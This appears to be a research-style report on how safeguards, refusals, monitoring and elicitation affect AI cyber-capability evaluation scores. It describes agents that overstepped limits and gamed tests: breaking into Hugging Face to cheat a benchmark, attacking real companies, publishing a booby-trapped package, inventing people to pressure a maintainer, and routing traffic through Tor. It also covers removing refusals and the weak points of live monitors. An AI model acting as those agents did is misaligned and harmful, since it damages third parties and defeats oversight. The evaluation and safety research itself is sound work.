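| AISI | Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | "Cyber safeguards disabled" | Not specified in the summary |

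Only OpenAI's ExploitGym run came close to a helpful-only test, and OpenAI was testing its own models. Irregular and AISI tested models with filters off, but at least some of those models still showed trained caution. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports, citing AISI's technical account of the July test, that some of Mythos 5's internal guardrails activated and held it back from more extensive hacking. The attacks it held back from were outside the exercise, so this restraint would not have lowered its score on the range.

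How much a filters-off score understates ability depends on the model. Mythos 5.1 was already close to the maximum on the Firefox test, and on ExploitBench refusals could account for at most 3.4 of the 16 capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to judge. With the system-level filters off, it completed only 2.0% of OpenAI's most sensitive security requests. But in AISI's July test, with its cyber classifiers off, it put a server with exploit payloads on the public internet while looking for a way into the range. It was clearly not refusing everything in that test, so the 2.0% figure is weak evidence of how often Sol refuses on a range.

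The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models to the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI agents. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, but the report assesses misalignment, not hacking skill. CAISI has published cyber results for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which a tester can run on its own machines without any developer's filter. Google DeepMind is a member of the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum's three stages describe its members' practice in general and don't identify the model version behind any particular score.

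The most useful experiment would run one cyber suite on three versions of the same model: the public product, the same model with its filters off, and a helpful-only version. Comparing the first two would show how much the filters lower scores, and comparing the last two would show roughly how much refusals do. Anthropic's results for Opus 4.7 cover only the first comparison. With safeguards on, the model scored 66 points lower on CyberGym and 45 lower on partial control of Firefox, but only about 1 point lower on full Firefox exploits, which it rarely achieved even with them off. The results don't include a helpful-only version, so it's unclear whether trained caution also limited the model's exploits. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber does cover trained refusals, but it measures compliance rather than skill.

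### The incidents of July 2026

Testing unfiltered models requires an environment that can contain them, and in July 2026 several environments failed to do so. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving ExploitGym tasks without internet access broke into Hugging Face. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that helped investigate, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

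Epoch AI wrote that the attack required at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, and that the models carried it out to cheat on a benchmark. It argued that their ability should not have surprised anyone, because models with disabled safeguards had already done well on ExploitGym, ExploitBench and AISI's ranges. On that view, tests of unfiltered models had already revealed hacking skills that scores from the public products would have hidden.

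OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The search turned up three incidents, involving six runs. All were capture-the-flag exercises in Irregular's environment, where the prompt said there was no internet access and a configuration mistake had left it open:

- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
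- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in the public Python registry. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as severe. Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models had a similar problem. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that Meta's models also reached outside systems during Irregular's evaluations.

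AISI's incident was different because it had deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. Security staff noticed because the agent was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

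Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. This suggests a real difference between the models, but the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. The setup also mattered. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 for the company's own advanced simulations, compared with about 1 in 12 at AISI. AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access and set no explicit limits on its use. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules.

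An agent's failure on a task is poor evidence about its skill if its instructions led it to think the task was impossible.

### What changed afterwards

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most evaluation activity. By then it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests. Under the plan it had set out after the incident, staff must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and they check that a task can be solved by the intended route.

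Anthropic now has live monitors that can block an action during a test, and outside partners must meet requirements before they run its pre-release models without cyber safeguards. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and now has people reviewing far more of what models do. OpenAI said it would review how it assesses testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects of them on isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. If OpenAI grants fewer of these requests, some outside testers will get a more restricted model than before, and their new scores won't be comparable with their old ones.

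### Whether safer tests lower the scores

Some of the new restrictions could make models look weaker than they are. Irregular argues that scenarios are less realistic without internet access, because real attackers use the internet. An agent that can't download the right debugger may fail to finish an exploit it could otherwise complete. Testers can avoid most of this problem by installing tools in advance or allowing downloads only from an approved list, though they have to guess what the agent will need.

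Scores could also drop because they have become more accurate. Blocking internet access removes successes like GPT-5's three Cybench solves with answers it found online, which makes the lower score a better measure of skill. Agents that can't spend hours on outside targets may also have more of their budget left for the intended one.

Live monitoring could have a larger effect, because a monitor that stops a run works like a filter. Almost everything an agent does in a hacking test looks like an attack, and Irregular says that existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag legitimate actions in its tests. The filter on the public product wouldn't work as a monitor either. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents but also fired on nearly every ExploitBench run. A usable monitor has to allow an attack on the simulated server and stop the same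 attack on a real one.

False alarms will be far more common than real ones. If 1 run in 10,000 goes outside its limits and a monitor wrongly stops 1% of the rest, it will stop about 100 harmless runs for each dangerous one. Losing 1% of runs hardly changes a score. The damage is much greater if the monitor judges each action separately, since long runs give it more chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly stops a run at 1 action in 1,000, and a model would solve 60% of its tasks if left alone:

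| Length of task | Runs wrongly stopped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 actions | 4.9% | 57% |
| 300 actions | 26% | 44% |

In this hypothetical case, the model is equally good at short and long tasks but scores 13 points lower on long ones. Cyber ranges and full exploits take many more steps than a typical capture-the-flag puzzle, so a monitor that stops runs on false alarms would lower scores most on the skills where models already seem to lag. Testers can reduce this error by having a person check each alarm and resume the run if it was false.

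Clearer instructions seem to be the simplest protection. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation by AISI in which Astra could attack open-source projects outside its assignment. Astra attacked them in 60 of 499 samples when the researchers had not addressed internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they had explicitly prohibited it. Stating the limits could also make a model more hesitant about attacks that are allowed. To check for this, a tester would have to compare the model's success rates under both sets of instructions.

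A cautious model may also stop because it mistakes the exercise for reality. Anthropic wants its models to stop when they find that a target is real. In a simulated replica of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. But good cyber ranges are built to look real, so a model that gets better at stopping may sometimes stop during a test, and the grader will record a failure. This would not trigger a filter, and the model might never write anything that looks like a refusal.

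Outside testers are also short of time. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations or more on a new model. The Claude runs that went wrong each took 10 to 34 hours of active work. Testers can run many long attempts in parallel, but they have little time to read the transcripts, fix a weak scaffold and try again. If staff must also check network access and review alarms in the same few days, elicitation will probably suffer first.

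So far, tighter conditions have not stopped the strongest models from scoring highly. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy two months after AISI resumed most of its testing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found a memory error in a common browser's JavaScript engine and turned it into working native code execution, with the browser's content sandbox disabled. Such successes show that the restrictions did not prevent those models from completing those tasks, but they don't establish whether a weaker model failed because of the restrictions.

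Testers can measure how much new test conditions lower scores by running an older model under both the old and the new conditions, if the old ones were safe enough to repeat. Irregular already tests a baseline model alongside each new one. The baseline's weights don't change, so any drop in its score after testers add a monitor or cut off the internet is an estimate of the new conditions' effect. Breaking the result down by subskill would show whether scores fall more for exploit writing than for web attacks or reverse engineering. The estimate would still be rough for a newer model, which may depend on the internet more or less than the old one did.

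## Open-weight models with refusals removed or extra cyber training

With a closed model, only the developer can make a helpful-only version, and outside testers get whatever version the developer gives them. But anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and run the original and modified versions on the same tasks with the same tools and budget. Because the tester controls the copy, the developer can't put a filter around it, update it halfway through a test or move the tester's account to a stricter tier.

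### One model, before and after

Testers can train refusals out of a model or edit its weights directly to suppress the internal signal that goes with a refusal. Direct editing doesn't need worked examples of hacking, so it is less likely to teach the model anything new. It can still damage other skills, so testers also have to check the edited model on harmless tasks.

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) used the editing method on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model. They asked each model to rewrite 70 pieces of safe Python code, some short snippets and others long web applications, so that they contained a database injection flaw. Code with such flaws is useful for training software that detects them. They ran every request three times.

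| Model size (parameters) | Code | Refused before the edit | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Long applications | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 billion | Short snippets | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7 billion | Long applications | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7 billion | Short snippets | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14 billion | Long applications | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 14 billion | Short snippets | 100% | 0% | 97% |

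Before the edit, the largest model had the lowest score, and the smallest did better than it on both kinds of code. After the edit, the largest model did about as well as the middle one or slightly better, and the smallest was far behind. The smallest model failed because it lacked skill. It often copied the safe code and only added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the function.

The middle model's results on long applications also test the correction that divides the score by the share of runs without a refusal. Before the edit, the model attempted 16 of 60 runs and succeeded in 13, so dropping the refusals gives an estimate of 81%. This is fairly close to the edited model's score of 90%, and with only 16 attempts the difference could be chance. The bounds that need no assumption about the refused runs, 22% to 95%, included the edited model's score but were too wide to be very useful.

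Planting one well-known kind of flaw in readable source code is much easier than exploiting a memory error in a compiled program, so these success rates can't be applied to exploit writing. But the experiment shows that a model with almost complete ability can score zero, and that removing refusals doesn't help a model that lacks the skill.

### Training gpt-oss to hack

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI did more than remove its refusals. It wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make the model once the weights were public. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss-120b as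 this attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods.

The first step was anti-refusal training, an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.

Next they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag tasks at high school and college level, plus some without a difficulty rating. The tasks covered cryptography, reverse engineering, binary exploitation, forensics and web attacks. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web. To keep it from looking up answers, the researchers blocked every site they could find that had solutions, along with most pages that named the challenge or contained its flag. They saw no cheating with the browser. They left the professional-level tasks out of training and used them for the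 final test.

The cyber training barely helped, raising the score on professional tasks by less than the margin of error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the cyber-trained version 3 points below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons. The original gpt-oss never refused in the cyber tests, so the anti-refusal training had nothing to recover. Browsing didn't help much either. The model chose not to browse in 74% of runs, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. When the researchers looked at why runs failed, they mostly found the kinds of mistakes an agent could make on any long task:

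- It wasted time on slow commands and misunderstood the time limits of its tools.
- It made formatting errors when it used the tools.
- It gave up on promising approaches too early, or guessed the answer.

These weaknesses would also lower its scores on long coding tasks, so they can't easily explain a lag that is specific to hacking.

The researchers then tried three more ways to draw out skill. For supervised training, they collected successful solutions by an internal predecessor of o3 and trained gpt-oss to imitate them. In a second version, gpt-oss first reworded the solutions in its own style, in case the unfamiliar style was the problem. Neither version helped. For best-of-k, the model proposed several possible next actions at every step and picked the one it thought best. This brought only a small gain. None of the added methods gained more than four percentage points.

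The third way was to attempt each task repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the success rate as attempts increased and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional tasks. This estimate probably extrapolates far beyond the data, since the model card describes only 16 runs per task. Someone searching downloaded source code for flaws can fail hundreds of times and keep going, but an intruder on a live network would probably be noticed long before attempt 367.

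The cyber ranges gave even less information. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0% on all five, so the results can't show whether the training helped. The paper implies that some models succeeded with hints, but the model card says that none solved any range even then. The paper used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the card used the released one, which may explain the difference.

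### Why biology came out differently

Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss this way for biology, with quite different results. On a test made up of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. After anti-refusal training and extra training on biology and web browsing, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The researchers attribute most of the biology model's gains to the removal of refusals and to better browsing.

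Anyone who tested only the released model on those questions would have concluded that it had no knowledge of the subject. But on capture-the-flag tasks, the released model's score was already a reasonable measure of what it could do in that setup. The difference presumably comes from the wording, since the biology questions are openly about threats and a capture-the-flag task is recognisably a game. The other three biology tests that OpenAI built or adapted looked harmless and drew few refusals.

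The anti-refusal step is worth running even when the tester expects it to have no effect, because refusal rates differ between tests as well as between models. The cyber result also comes from only one model, from mid-2025. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol refused or was blocked in most of its Cybench runs on an ordinary account.

### What the gpt-oss study could have missed

The gpt-oss result is fairly good evidence that the model had little hidden hacking skill. In the experiments with password-locked models, a few good demonstrations were often enough to restore a skill that researchers had hidden, but training gpt-oss on solved tasks produced no jump in performance.

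It is weaker evidence that nobody could have taught the model more. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better:

- The training set was small and patchy. It had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.
- The scaffold was simple, with only a terminal and a browser. Other researchers have improved hacking scores by splitting the work among several agents.
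- Some test results had margins of error several points wide, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed.

The study also reported its cyber results by difficulty, not by subskill. In the overall score, a loss in binary exploitation could therefore have cancelled out a real gain in web exploitation.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI agents, reviewed the method before release. OpenAI asked only for recommendations about catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published review. The first material METR saw came from an earlier trial of the method on o4-mini, a closed model.

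METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In one of the urgent ones, METR asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after the malicious fine-tuning, and to specify which failures came from refusal and which from lack of capability. OpenAI responded by adding results for a version of gpt-oss that had only the anti-refusal training. Readers can compare this version with the original and the fully fine-tuned model to separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of the extra training.

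METR counted five of its six urgent requests as implemented and the sixth as partly addressed. The sixth asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them. Of all 17 recommendations, OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight.

METR and two other reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on half. It declined to use best-of-N scaffolding in all its tests because it expected little further gain. That expectation may well have been right for gpt-oss, but OpenAI assumed, without measuring, that this part of the elicitation gap was small.

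Later reports acknowledge the same uncertainty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results on 50 capture-the-flag tasks from Irregular and says a stronger scaffold would probably raise the scores. It rates the model's risk partly by comparing it with similar open-weight models. That comparison can be fair if a weak scaffold lowers every model's scores equally, but the scores will then understate what all of the models can do.

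### Gemma without its refusals

OpenAI tested a model that never refused. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) found that Google's Gemma also never refused but still improved when its restrictions were removed, which is harder to interpret.

They took four open-weight models and compared each with a modified copy that other people had published with its refusals reduced. Two were versions of Gemma 4, with 31 and 26 billion parameters. The others were the 7-billion version of Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters. Each model worked as an agent on 30 small security tasks, five times per task. There were six tasks of each kind:

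- find a planted flaw and name the file, the function and the cause
- check whether an attacker could reach the flawed code
- prove that the flaw can be triggered
- confirm that a patch stops it
- write a report that a defender could use

Automatic checks determined whether each run succeeded. The larger Gemma also ran with a prompt stating that the work was authorised, and with a prompt meant to get around refusals. That made 1,500 security runs in all.

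David and Gervais then used the same scaffold for 800 control runs on 20 ordinary coding tasks, such as finding a mistake in a cache key or repairing a short function. The coding columns below combine the two sets of control tasks, for 100 runs per model.

| Model | Security, official | Security, modified | Coding, official | Coding, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0% | 39% |
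| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1% | 0% |

The larger Gemma model went from 1 success in 150 runs to 21 once its restrictions were removed. The security columns alone suggest that safety training was suppressing its hacking skill, but neither version refused in any transcript. Telling the official model that the work was authorised didn't help (no successes in 150 runs), and neither did the prompt designed to get around refusals (one success).

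The modified Gemma reported its findings more precisely than the official version. Across all its security runs, it named the relevant function or other program element 81% of the time, compared with 41% for the official version. In one run, the official version opened the right file and described the problem plausibly but named the wrong function, while the modified version named the right one.

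### What the coding controls rule out

Before interpreting the results, David and Gervais set four conditions for saying that safety training specifically held back security work:

1. The modified model does better on the security tasks.
2. The official model refuses more, or leaves out more of the security work.
3. The official model loses its points in steps that the security work requires, and not through general planning or tool problems.
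4. The modified model doesn't show a similar advantage on ordinary coding.

Gemma clearly fails the fourth condition. The modified versions gained about 40 points on coding tasks that no safety training should affect, three to four times their gain on security, so the modification changed more than the willingness to hack.

The controls also count against the usual explanation that refusals cause a subskill lag. If they did, removing them should have narrowed the gap between coding and security. In the larger Gemma, the official version scored close to zero on both, while the modified version scored 39% on coding and 14% on security, a gap of 25 points. The two sets of tasks may not be equally hard, but the gap changed in the opposite direction from what refusals would produce.

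The official Gemma solved none of 100 simple coding runs. A current 31-billion-parameter model should solve some of them, so the scaffold probably suited it badly. An early version of the scaffold accepted only one exact format for the model's actions. With that version, the official Gemma failed all 50 runs in a subset of the security tasks because of tool errors, while the modified Gemma had one such failure in 50. David and Gervais then made the scaffold less strict, which removed the tool errors, but the official model still solved nothing in that subset. Part of the modified model's apparent gain from fewer restrictions may therefore come from a better fit with the scaffold, which is a matter of elicitation.

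Llama's modified copy, by contrast, hit tool failures in 124 of 150 security runs, compared with 35 for the official model, so the modification seems to have damaged its ability to work as an agent. Qwen's drop from eight successes to three could easily be chance. Other people made all four modified copies, so David and Gervais don't assume that the missing refusals are the only difference from the official models. Carleo and colleagues edited a Qwen2.5-Coder model of the same size themselves, checked it on harmless work before accepting it, and got a much cleaner result.

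No version of Gemma, with or without restrictions, proved that a flaw could be triggered or confirmed that a patch stopped it. These were the hardest tasks, and each version had 30 runs at each kind. Of the five kinds of task, proving a trigger is the closest to writing an exploit, so refusals should have lowered scores the most there. In one failed run, the modified Gemma wrote a convincing report on a crash in a parser, naming the right file and function, but never produced the working check that the task required.

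This rules out the simplest explanation, that the models had the skill all along and refusals were hiding it. It doesn't quite prove that they lack the skill, because a scaffold that suits a model badly could also keep its score at zero on the hardest tasks.

### Open models against the closed frontier

The leading open-weight models rarely refuse cyber tasks, so comparing them with closed models gives an idea of how far behind their hacking skills are. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this lag as the number of months between the release of each open model and that of the closed model that performed about as well.

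GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short cyber tasks, which put it four months behind. The two models performed similarly at all four difficulty levels, though only 8 of the tasks were at expert level. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. The lag had been 6 to 10 months in AISI's tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025.

On The Last Ones, the 32-step range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro didn't reach the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the strongest closed model of its time. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going.

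Refusals had little effect on AISI's tests of V4-Pro. The model occasionally declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past this by repeating the refused tasks a few times, so the refusals were at least partly random.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also measured how far one model trails another, not how far a model's hacking trails its own coding, which is its subskill lag. A model that is four months behind another in everything can have no subskill lag.

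Price is one reason elicitation could matter more for open models. A full range run cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times and keep the best result.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in mid-July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with US models whose system-level safeguards were off. Kimi K3 still had its own safeguards, but they didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks.

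| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution | Not given here | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts. On ExploitBench, where each task is a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it reached the lower levels but never the top one. Refusals can't explain that, because the model attempted the tasks. The remaining explanations are a lack of skill or weak elicitation.

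The comparison is preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model let the two institutes run only some of their tests, and they estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released the weights.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests of a copy that Irregular ran itself, without relying on Moonshot's servers. The model did well on short technical tasks, including some involving memory corruption and browser exploitation. It was the first open-weight model to solve a task in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, where GLM-5.2 had solved none. On FrontierCyber, which asks for open-ended research on real targets, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed success.

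Irregular concludes that open models trail closed frontier models more in reliability over long tasks than in basic security knowledge. This fits the failures OpenAI saw in gpt-oss a year earlier, when the model lost time and abandoned good ideas. The ExploitBench result fits less neatly, because a full exploit requires particular skills as well as reliability over a long task, and the available scores don't show which of these Kimi K3 lacked.

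The weak cyber results may also come from how Moonshot trained the model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects them with allegations of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The US science advisor, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. If the allegation is true, the stronger model's refusals and filters would have kept most exploits out of the answers Moonshot collected. Refusals in one model could then cause a real lack of skill in another, which removing refusals would not fix. This is speculation, and ordinary differences in computing power or training data could produce the same gap.

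### A reduction that outsiders can check

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and planned to publish the weights. Anthropic had tried something similar with Opus 4.7, but outsiders couldn't examine that model's weights. If Moonshot publishes the weights, anyone can test whether the skill is gone or merely suppressed.

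Evaluators could compare K3.1 Pro with K3 on the same cyber and coding tasks. If K3.1 Pro did better at coding but worse at hacking, they could remove its refusals and test it again. If its hacking score then recovered, the drop would have come mostly from refusals. If the score stayed low, fine-tuning the model on a few solved tasks could show whether the skill was still in the weights.

A mild reduction may not last. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it prepared the training data for gpt-oss. Once its refusals were removed, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose training data had not been cut this way. Moonshot may have used a stronger method.

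Testers would also need tasks on which Kimi K3 scored above zero. It scored zero on arbitrary code execution in ExploitBench, so a zero for K3.1 Pro wouldn't reveal any reduction. A drop would be easier to detect at the lower levels, such as crashing the engine or reading memory outside an array.

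## Scaffolds, tools and compute: gains from better elicitation after release

Outsiders would need Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to check whether Moonshot really reduced the model's hacking skill, but they can raise a model's score in many ways without its weights. Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can write better prompts for it, connect it to better tools or pay for longer runs. These changes can raise the score a lot even though the model itself hasn't changed.

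A release-day score is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that solves 40% of a set of tasks can solve at least that many, and may solve more with a better setup. How much more depends on how good the first setup was and how much work people put into improving it afterwards.

### Six ways to raise a score

- Better prompts can tell the model to plan before it acts, or carry the lessons of a failed attempt into the next one.
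- Specialised tools spare the model work that it does badly. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into something like source code, and a debugger shows what is in memory while the program runs.
- Retries give the model several fresh starts, and one success is enough.
- Longer budgets let a single attempt run for more tokens, turns or hours. The scaffold usually has to summarise the early steps, because a long run outgrows the text that a model can read at once.
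- Several agents can share a task. One might plan the attack while others carry out the steps.
- Light fine-tuning trains the model a little further, for instance on its own successful runs. This one does need the weights, or a developer who sells fine-tuning as a service.

### How much retries help

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

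1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 20%, the model has a 67% chance of solving the task within five attempts and an 89% chance within ten.

In practice, repeated attempts raise scores by less than they would if a model had the same chance of solving every task. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), a study from the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested OpenAI's models on 85 tasks from InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-4 solved 47% of them with one attempt and 62% with ten, while GPT-4o went from 30% to 50%. If GPT-4 had had a 47% chance on every task, ten attempts would have brought it to 99.8%.

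The formula overshoots here because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks 91% of the time and the other half 3% of the time, so its average is again 47%. After ten attempts it will have solved nearly all of the first half but only 26% of the second. That makes 63% overall, close to GPT-4's real score. The formula always overestimates when given the average p of a mixed set, so testers should apply it to each task and then average the results.

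*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Princeton University, did this with 12 runs of each task. If c of n runs succeeded, the chance that a random k of the n runs include at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 3 successes in 12 runs and k = 5, this gives 1 − 126/792, or 84%.

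Wei and colleagues set k, the number of attempts, to 1 for live targets, such as a login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords. So a score based on many attempts is better evidence of skill at reverse engineering and cryptography than of skill at breaking into live networks.

Scores depend on the size of each attempt as well as the number of attempts. *CT0* (2026), a report on a model for security work, warns that if a developer publishes a Cybench score without stating the budget, readers can't tell how much of the score comes from the model and how much from the budget.

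### InterCode-CTF, from 29% to 95%

InterCode-CTF shows how far a published score can fall below what good elicitation later reaches.

| Date | Tester | Setup | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The benchmark's creators | GPT-4 with a simple loop | 40 of 100 |
| March 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 | 24 of 81 (29%) |
| September 2024 | The EnIGMA project | Interactive tools built for hacking | 72 of 100 |
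| December 2024 | Palisade Research | GPT-4o, with plans by o1-preview | 81 of 85 (95%) |

*InterCode* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, says that people and agents can rarely solve such challenges in a single attempt. Yet the simple loop allowed an agent only ten actions per task. In Palisade's version, the agent saw only its last five steps, with each result cut to 500 characters.

Turtayev and colleagues changed this over a few weeks. They let the agent see its full history and seven times as much of each result, installed the tools that earlier runs had tried to use, and required a fixed command format. The agent also had to write a thought before each action. The final version added one planning step, 30 turns and five attempts per task.

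The table mixes different models, and the task sets differ slightly because DeepMind and Palisade each left out tasks they considered unsolvable. Palisade's results include a cleaner comparison using the same model. GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks with the old loop and ten attempts, and 79 with the new setup and only five attempts, without o1-preview's help in planning. The setup therefore accounts for a gain of 36 tasks.

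No single change explains the gain. When the researchers undid one change at a time, most reversals reduced the number of solved tasks by two to four, which could be due to chance. The largest drop, eight tasks, came from going back to the old way of reading commands out of free text. Badly chosen formats also caused some of Gemma's failures in the tests of models without refusals.

Memorised answers may account for some of the 95%. The tasks come from a public competition, and an agent based on an older model, GPT-3.5, sometimes submitted the flag of a different task when it was stuck. Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right, seven of them probably because the tasks were easy. They couldn't settle whether memorisation raised the score, but it would have helped GPT-4o in the old loop too, so it can hardly explain a jump from 43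 to 79.

### What $36 of computing buys

Palisade's researchers improved the agent by hand. Wei and colleagues asked how far an attacker could get by letting the model improve itself without outside help. They assumed an attacker with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 32 billion parameters, and eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36 in total.

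They tried five methods on 36 InterCode tasks that they had kept out of training:

- more attempts per task, up to ten
- more rounds per attempt, up to 30
- prompt refinement, in which the model reads its failed attempt and rewrites the task prompt before the next one
- self-training, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own successful runs
- workflow refinement, in which the model redesigns its own scaffold

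With a single attempt, the agent's success rate was 58%. Prompt refinement, the best method, raised this by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. It needs only one extra model call per attempt, and it beat plain retries because each attempt could avoid the last one's mistakes. Extra rounds helped less than they might have because the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.

Fine-tuning a model on just 33 of its own successful runs for five passes raised its scores on tasks it hadn't seen. After ten passes, its answers became more alike, so it gained less from each retry.

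Part of the 40% improvement comes from retries, because the starting score was measured with one attempt and the improved score with several. Against a target that allows only one attempt, an attacker has to rely on more rounds or on work done beforehand, such as self-training. Wei and colleagues conclude that with so little computing power, the main risk comes from targets that allow retries. The tasks were also easy. On professional-level tasks, OpenAI's fine-tuning, best-of-k sampling and browsing each raised gpt-oss's score by at most four points.

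### Gains measured in training compute

A 20-point gain on one benchmark is hard to compare with a 10-point gain on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the estimated factor by which the computing power used in training would have to increase for a model to reach the same score without the improvement.

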